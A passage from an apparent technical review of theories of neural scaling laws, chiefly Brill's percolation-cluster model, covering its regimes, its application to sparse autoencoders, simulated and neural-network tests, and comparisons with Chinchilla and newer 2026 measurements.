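| At or below p_c, model size | c/D < α | c/D | Sharma and Kaplan, but with many clusters |
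| At or below p_c, dataset size | c/D > α/(1+α) | α/(1+α) | Michaud and colleagues; Hutter when c/D is infinite |
| At or below p_c, dataset size | c/D < α/(1+α) | c/D | Bahri and colleagues, but with many clusters |
| Above p_c, model or dataset size | None | c/D, with D rising from 4 towards d | Sharma and Kaplan; Bahri and colleagues |
| Contrast: no percolation | Assumed power law in feature strengths | Depends on that power law | Maloney and colleagues |

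This result helps the manifold theory most, because it removes the need to assume that sonnets, Python code and chess games lie on one connected surface. Separate surfaces produce the same law as long as c/D is below α. That condition is hard to meet if α is small. If α is 0.083, as measured in the Pythia models, a ReLU network would follow the manifold law only if the clusters had more than about 48 dimensions. If they had four, language would be well within the quanta regime.

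### Gradual learning and sudden abilities

Michaud and colleagues proposed all-or-nothing quanta partly to explain why language models seem to gain some abilities suddenly as they grow. If an ability depends on one quantum, it should appear at the model size where the network first has room for that quantum. In Brill's model, a network keeps improving on large clusters while it starts learning smaller ones, so even an ability that depends on a single quantum may improve smoothly.

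The corrected allocation makes Brill's picture somewhat less gradual. A network with c = 4 and α = 1 should start on the 50th cluster when N reaches about 390. It starts with two units, so the loss on that cluster halves at once. The loss then declines smoothly, reaching a tenth of its original value when N is about 2,760. In general, the initial drop removes a fraction (c/D)/(1 + c/D) of the cluster's loss, which is a third when c/D is 1/2 and nine tenths when c/D is 9. The all-or-nothing quantum is the limit of very large c/D, so the disagreement is about how easily networks can fit each cluster's function.

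Song, Liu and colleagues, two of whom also co-wrote the quantization paper, found evidence of gradual learning in small artificial problems. They split a task into subtasks and measured how many neurons a network devoted to each. The loss on a subtask was inversely proportional to its number of neurons, which corresponds to c/D = 1. As the networks grew, the ratios between the subtasks' neuron counts stayed constant. Brill's allocation also predicts constant ratios among clusters the network has already learned, because n_k depends on rank in the same way at every N. The agreement covers only part of Brill's model, which also requires a growing network to keep learning new clusters.

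Abilities can appear suddenly even when learning is gradual. Brill notes that other researchers explain this by composition, where a network completes a task only if it gets every subtask right. If a task has ten independent subtasks and the network gets each one right half of the time, it completes the whole task about once in a thousand attempts. If it gets each one right 95 percent of the time, it completes the task about 60 percent of the time. Brill also cites Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues, who argue that some apparent jumps come from scoring methods that give no credit for partial success. Brill's model is compatible with both explanations, but it weakens the simpler explanation that each jump happens because the network has learned a new quantum.

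### Features for context and features for position

In a paper on the features inside trained networks, Brill bases two categories of feature on the distinction between learning more clusters and fitting each one better. Context features identify the cluster an input belongs to. Other researchers have found neurons in the Pythia models that respond to French text, to code in the programming language Go and to US patent documents, and Brill interprets these as context features. Component features give the input's position within its cluster, which the network needs to compute the cluster's function. A third category, surface features, covers patterns that come from the format of the data.

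The mix of context and component features should depend on p. At or below the threshold, a network needs many of both. Just above it, one low-dimensional cluster dominates, so a few of each should be enough. Far above it, there are no contexts to distinguish, but the network needs many component features because the cluster has so many dimensions. Since only one cluster applies to a given input, most context features should be inactive, while the component features of the relevant cluster should be active together. Brill expects each such set to form a four-dimensional feature, whereas the best-known multidimensional features in language models, which represent the days of the week and the months, are circles.

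The boundary between the two categories is not sharp, because large clusters contain subclusters that are statistically similar to the whole, and a network could treat each subcluster as a separate context. Brill and Carlson build this nesting into their later version of the model by assigning a hidden variable to every cluster and subcluster. An input's correct output depends on all the variables along its path from the whole cluster down to the single point. In this version, fitting a cluster's function more finely amounts to learning more hidden variables, so refinement looks like acquiring additional, smaller quanta.

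### An application to sparse autoencoders

The allocation formulas do not depend on percolation. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025), Michaud, who also led the quantization paper, Gorton and McGrath apply them to sparse autoencoders, which are used to study neural networks. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a network's internal activity as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each entry, called a latent, will correspond to one meaningful feature. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath ask how an autoencoder should divide N latents among features of unequal frequency.

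They assume that the i-th most common feature occurs with frequency proportional to i^(-(1+α)), and that the loss on a feature with n_i latents falls as n_i^(-β), where β plays the role of c/D. A feature that is either present or absent needs only one latent. A feature whose values form a circle can use dozens, because as latents are added, each covers a shorter arc and the loss falls slightly.

Brill's two regimes then differ in how many features the autoencoder discovers. If α is less than β, the number grows in proportion to N. If β is less than α, it grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)), and a growing share of the latents covers common features more finely. A single common manifold feature can be enough to cause this. In a simulation with α = 0.5, only the most common feature was a manifold, and the others needed only one latent each. When β was much smaller than α, an autoencoder with 100 million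 latents discovered only 3 million features. Brill assumes that all clusters are equally hard to fit, but this result suggests that a single hard cluster could take up most of a network's capacity in the same way.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath could not establish which regime real autoencoders are in. They sorted the latents of two autoencoders from Gemma Scope, a public collection trained on Google's Gemma models, by how often each was active. The frequencies fell with slopes of −0.74 and −0.57, from which they inferred an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. But they define the slope as −(1+α), so α should be about −0.26 and −0.43, which would put these autoencoders in the harmless regime for any positive β. Even the corrected values are weak evidence, because the frequencies of latents can differ from those of the underlying features. For example, if several latents share one manifold, each is active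 less often than the feature.

Their experiments on artificial manifolds give better grounds for optimism. On hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, β was only about 0.05, and the spheres could absorb at least 10,000 latents. But when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, as they would if a feature could be present more or less strongly, the loss stopped improving after about two latents per dimension. The researchers consider this second geometry more realistic. They also looked at the Gemma Scope autoencoders, where many latents crowded onto one low-dimensional manifold would point in almost the same direction, and found few that did. Some autoencoders had between 10 and 100 latents with a very close neighbour, but in the one they examined, those neighbours did not activate once across more than 250 million tokens of text.

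## How far the combined theory has been tested

Brill first tested the scaling formulas on simulated clusters, using a simple learning method instead of a neural network. Later experiments used neural networks but tested less of the theory.

### Nearest neighbours on simulated clusters

Brill simulated percolation at the threshold on a tree in which each site has 200 neighbours, as it would in a lattice with 100 dimensions. Each cluster grew outwards from a starting site. Brill kept clusters of 300 to 30 million sites and put 316 clusters in each dataset. Each site's target value was the value of the site it grew from plus random noise, so values changed gradually across a cluster. Brill then rescaled the values so that every cluster had the same average and spread.

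The learning method was nearest-neighbour regression, which predicts a site's value from the closest training example. It is piecewise constant, so c is 2, and with D = 4 the loss on one cluster should fall as n^(-1/2) for n examples. The same exponent follows from the geometry of the clusters. In a four-dimensional cluster, the distance to the nearest example is proportional to n^(-1/4). Paths through a cluster wander, so the number of steps to that example is proportional to the square of the distance, or n^(-1/2). The values drift like a random walk, so the squared error is proportional to the number of steps and should also fall as n^(-1/2).

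Brill used training examples to represent both capacity and data. He chose how many examples to take from each cluster when imitating a network dividing up its capacity, and let each cluster's size determine the number when imitating a limited dataset.

Brill tested the predicted division of capacity among clusters by varying how many clusters received capacity and how steeply the amount fell with cluster rank. Among 2,000 random combinations of these two settings, with a capacity of 500 units, those with the lowest loss were close to the predicted optimum. Brill then ran the scaling experiments with 50 random seeds, each producing a new dataset. The median losses followed the predicted curves for both model size and dataset size.

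However, Brill supplied much of what a network would have to learn for itself by giving the method the full graph of every cluster and the cluster each point belonged to. The loss on every cluster fell at the predicted rate, but the number of examples needed before the decline began varied between clusters. Brill therefore fitted a scale factor for each cluster, which set how many examples counted as one unit of capacity. These factors ranged from 1 to about 20, with a typical value of 5, and the predictions had no other free parameters. The match therefore shows that the formulas correctly combine many single-cluster curves into one total, but not that a learner could find the clusters.

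The experiment also tested only part of the theory. With c/D at 1/2, scaling with model size is in the manifold regime and scaling with data is on the boundary between regimes. The loss should follow the quanta law for model size at larger values of c, which Brill left to future work.

The match also cannot test the disputed ranking step, because growing clusters from starting sites favours large ones. The choice of 316 clusters reflects this. Among clusters that reach 300 sites, about one in 316 exceeds 30 million sites when grown this way, compared with about one in 32 million in a list of all the clusters on a lattice.

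### Neural networks on a single cluster

In a later project that Brill mentored, researchers gave the sites of one critical cluster coordinates in ordinary space. They placed each site a random step away from the one before it. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so this kept the branches apart. The learner was given only the coordinates, not the graph. Nearest-neighbour regression gave a slope of −0.49 on a log-log plot, against a predicted −0.5, and the number of dimensions of the surrounding space made no difference. This is good evidence that the cluster's own dimension of 4 controls the error.

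ReLU networks should have reached a slope of −1, but two sets of runs gave shallower slopes of about −0.7 and −0.5, even though the researchers tuned the training extensively. They generated the target values with random "teacher" networks, as Sharma and Kaplan had done.

The researchers considered whether poor training or tuning had distorted the slopes, or whether the data lacked the intended dimension. Some methods estimated the dimension at about 4, but the one Sharma and Kaplan had used did not. The researchers also suspected that the target functions were too simple, because the random teachers varied little over the region the data covered. Deeper, more nonlinear teachers produced the expected slope, but only over a twofold range of scale. Targets made from sums of random waves produced it over a tenfold range at most, and networks were slow to learn them.

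Simple targets do not convincingly explain the shallow slopes. In Sharma and Kaplan's theory, unusually simple functions are easier to approximate, so their slopes should be steeper than −1. Imperfect training better explains the shallow slopes, since the slope flattens if larger networks fall further short of their best possible loss. The researchers also found neural scaling results hard to reproduce in general, so the failure is not strong evidence against percolation clusters in particular. But the theory still lacks clear confirmation in neural networks, even for one cluster.

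### Reading hidden variables from a network

Brill and Carlson trained networks on percolation data for a different purpose, to give interpretability researchers test cases in which they already know what the network should have learned. Here, it should have learned the hidden variables of the clusters and subclusters. Each variable has a random value, and a point's target is the rescaled sum of the values for every cluster and subcluster that contains it.

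One dataset was a single cluster of 200,000 points. The other started as 2 million points in many clusters, but Brill and Carlson removed every cluster with fewer than 500 points. They trained one ReLU network on each dataset, using 100 coordinates per point as input. The table shows how much of the variation in the targets each method explained.

| Method | One cluster | Many clusters |
|---|---|---|
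| Linear (ridge) regression | 51% | 39% |
| Nearest neighbour | 94% | 86% |
| Neural network | 94% | 88% |

Brill and Carlson treat the nearest-neighbour score, which uses the full dataset, as an estimate of the best achievable performance. The networks learned the task well by that standard.

Brill and Carlson then fitted linear probes, which are linear formulas for predicting a hidden variable from a network's internal activations. The probes predicted the variables more accurately than similar formulas applied to the raw coordinates. The advantage was smaller for variables that cover large parts of a cluster, perhaps because the positions of the points already reveal them. They found no sign that the network builds up the hierarchy layer by layer.

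These results support using the data to test interpretability methods, but one network per dataset is not enough to measure a scaling exponent. Training networks of many sizes on the data would test Brill's prediction for α without the bias of the 2024 simulations, because Brill and Carlson drew the cluster sizes from the s^(-5/2) distribution of a full lattice. The test would have to keep the small clusters, since by Brill and Carlson's formula only about one point in twenty lies in a cluster of 500 or more.

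Brill and Carlson note that probes show only correlations, so establishing that a network uses the hidden variables would require intervening on its activations. Their data also consist of vectors labelled with a single number, while language models work with sequences of tokens. Their model shares two other limitations with the 2024 model: placement is random, and there are no parts that combine into wholes.

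### Comparison with Chinchilla

Brill suggests that language lies below the percolation threshold, because language models handle so many unrelated tasks. Brill also cites a 2016 study by Youn and colleagues, who found nearly disconnected clusters of related concepts across many languages. Brill proposes searching for percolation clusters in natural data as future work, so for now the comparison with language models relies on scaling exponents.

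The best-known measurements come from Chinchilla, a family of language models that Hoffmann and colleagues described in 2022. They fitted the loss with the formula

L = E + A/P^0.34 + B/T^0.28,

where P is the number of parameters, T is the number of training tokens and E is the irreducible loss, which remains because text is partly unpredictable. Besiroglu and colleagues reanalysed the data in 2024 and obtained exponents of 0.35 for model size and 0.37 for data, each with an uncertainty of 0.02.

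Brill predicts a model-size exponent of 1 for scaling with effective capacity, N, rather than parameter count, P. Nobody knows how N depends on P in a language model. The two are equal in an infinitely wide network, but Brill conjectures that N is smaller than P in networks that learn their own features, because those features are not independent. N also depends on architecture, since a network with one very narrow layer has limited capacity however many parameters its other layers contain.

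Brill therefore considers two possibilities. If N equals P, the predicted exponent is 1, and Chinchilla is far from the theoretical limit. If N is proportional to the network's width, which grows as P^0.387 in the Chinchilla family, the predicted exponent is 0.387, and Chinchilla is close to the limit. With ten times as many parameters, the reducible part of the loss would fall by 90 percent in the first case and by 59 percent in the second. At the measured exponent of 0.35, it would fall by 55 percent.

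There is no such conversion for data because T is a count. Brill predicts an exponent of 0.5 but treats it as a limit, so lower measurements do not contradict the prediction. Brill concludes that language models could still learn somewhat more efficiently from data.

The error in the ranking step implies that α is not fixed at 1, in which case the theory can fit both exponents. A data exponent of 0.37 corresponds to an α of about 0.59, and the model-size exponent of 0.35 then requires N to grow roughly as P^0.6. This fit would be little evidence for the theory, because there is one adjustable unknown for each measurement.

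Research on network width gives some support to Brill's second possibility. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) studied superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct lists of features. When the networks represented only the most frequent features, the loss depended on how frequent the remaining features were, much as in the quanta theory. When the networks represented all the features with overlapping directions, the loss was inversely proportional to the width m for a wide range of frequency distributions. This is because the average squared overlap between random directions in m dimensions is 1/m.

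The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that Liu and colleagues measured a width exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04 for open language models. This is close to the exponent of 1 that Brill's theory predicts if N is proportional to width. Multiplying 0.91 by 0.387 gives 0.35, the measured Chinchilla exponent. But Liu and colleagues' explanation requires neither clusters nor a power law in the data, so the agreement does not favour Brill's theory over theirs. The review also cautions that the measurements do not identify what causes the loss to scale throughout a network.

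### Newer measurements

In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) refitted the Chinchilla data and measured exponents for small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Some of their networks used standard rules for setting initial weights and learning rates, while others used maximal update parameterisation, a newer scheme designed for networks of different widths. The two sets of experiments also differed in context length and batch size.

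| Prediction or measurement | Model-size exponent | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Brill's theory, N equal to P | 1 | 0.5 |
| Brill's theory, N proportional to width | 0.387 | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla, 2022 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Chinchilla, 2024 reanalysis | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Two-layer transformers, standard rules | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| Two-layer transformers, newer scheme | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Four-layer transformers, newer scheme | 0.51 | 0.36 |

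An exponent of 0.5 for model size exceeds the supposed limit of 0.387, but that limit assumes Chinchilla's relation between width and parameter count, which may not hold for other networks. Measured exponents vary enough that a close match with any single value is weak evidence for the theory. Even within the Chinchilla data, fitting each model size separately gave data exponents from about 0.3 to 0.6.

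Barkeshli and colleagues also found that Michaud and colleagues had left out the irreducible loss when they measured an exponent α of 0.083 in the Pythia models. Including it nearly doubled α, to about 0.16, and greatly improved the fit. The new exponent is still much smaller than Brill's value of 1.

### Scaling laws without power laws in the data

In their main experiments, Barkeshli and colleagues challenge a more basic premise, that scaling laws come from power laws in the data. They trained two-layer transformers to predict the next node in a random walk on a random graph with about 8,000 nodes and 50,000 links. Most nodes had a similar number of links, and the correlation between steps of a walk faded exponentially, so the data contained no power law.

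The loss still followed a power law, with an average exponent of 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for data. Power laws fitted the curves much better than exponentials. Barkeshli and colleagues also say that the manifold theory does not seem to apply either, since sequences of discrete symbols have no obvious manifold. They suggest that larger networks may be easier to optimise and so reach a lower loss in the same number of training steps.

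Brill's theory might not apply to this task, because each input symbol corresponds directly to a node, much as in the algorithmic datasets Brill excludes. The graph is also a finite table of transitions, so it cannot provide the endless new detail that language might. Barkeshli and colleagues found that these results depended on careful tuning, while the language results seemed more robust. Still, if power laws can arise without clusters, finding one in a language model is weak evidence that clusters caused it.

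A second set of experiments used text of increasing complexity. In the simplest version, each token depended only on the one before it, with probabilities taken from real text. The model-size exponent was 0.98 and the data exponent was 0.55, close to Brill's values of 1 and 0.5. The model-size exponent fell to 0.55 for text generated by a one-layer transformer, and to 0.50 for text generated by a two-layer transformer, about the same as for natural language. The data exponents stayed near 0.5.

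This supports Brill's general view that the data distribution shapes the exponents. It fits less well with a single value of α for all high-dimensional data. Brill could attribute the decline to a rise in p above the threshold, where the dimension of the dominant cluster increases, but that would conflict with the suggestion that language is below the threshold.

### Deriving the data exponent from text

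Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, calculate the data exponent from two measurable properties of text. Their argument concerns how far back a model can learn to look when it predicts the next token:

1. The correlation between tokens n positions apart falls as n^(-β).
2. With T training tokens, random noise in the measured correlations is proportional to T^(-1/2). A model can detect a correlation only if it exceeds this noise, so the longest useful context grows as T^(1/(2β)).
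3. The uncertainty about the next token, given the previous n, approaches its floor as n^(-γ).
4. Substituting the longest useful context for n gives a reducible loss proportional to T^(-γ/(2β)).

Cagnetta and colleagues measured γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88 for TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models. These values give a data exponent of 0.185. For a collection of Wikipedia articles, γ = 0.265 and β = 0.94 give 0.141. The predictions agreed well with the learning curves of transformers trained on each collection. When the researchers used β and γ to rescale the curves for different context lengths, the curves fell onto a single line, which is a more demanding test than matching one slope.

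Cagnetta and colleagues could not calculate γ from word counts, so they estimated it from the losses of trained models, although different architectures gave consistent values. They fitted those losses without subtracting an irreducible part, so their exponents are hard to compare with Chinchilla's. With their data, the useful context reached only a few tens of tokens, while current models can use more than 100,000.

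Like Brill's theory, theirs has two ways for a model to improve, and the slower one sets the exponent. A model can use longer contexts or make better use of the context it already has. In their experiments, the second was faster, so the improvement from using longer contexts set the exponent.

Cagnetta and colleagues disagree with Brill about which properties of the data matter. They derive the exponent from how correlations fade with the distance between two words in a sentence. Brill's model contains nothing like this distance because he places the data's structure at random. If Cagnetta and colleagues' account holds at larger scales, Brill's model leaves out the information that determines how quickly language models learn from data.
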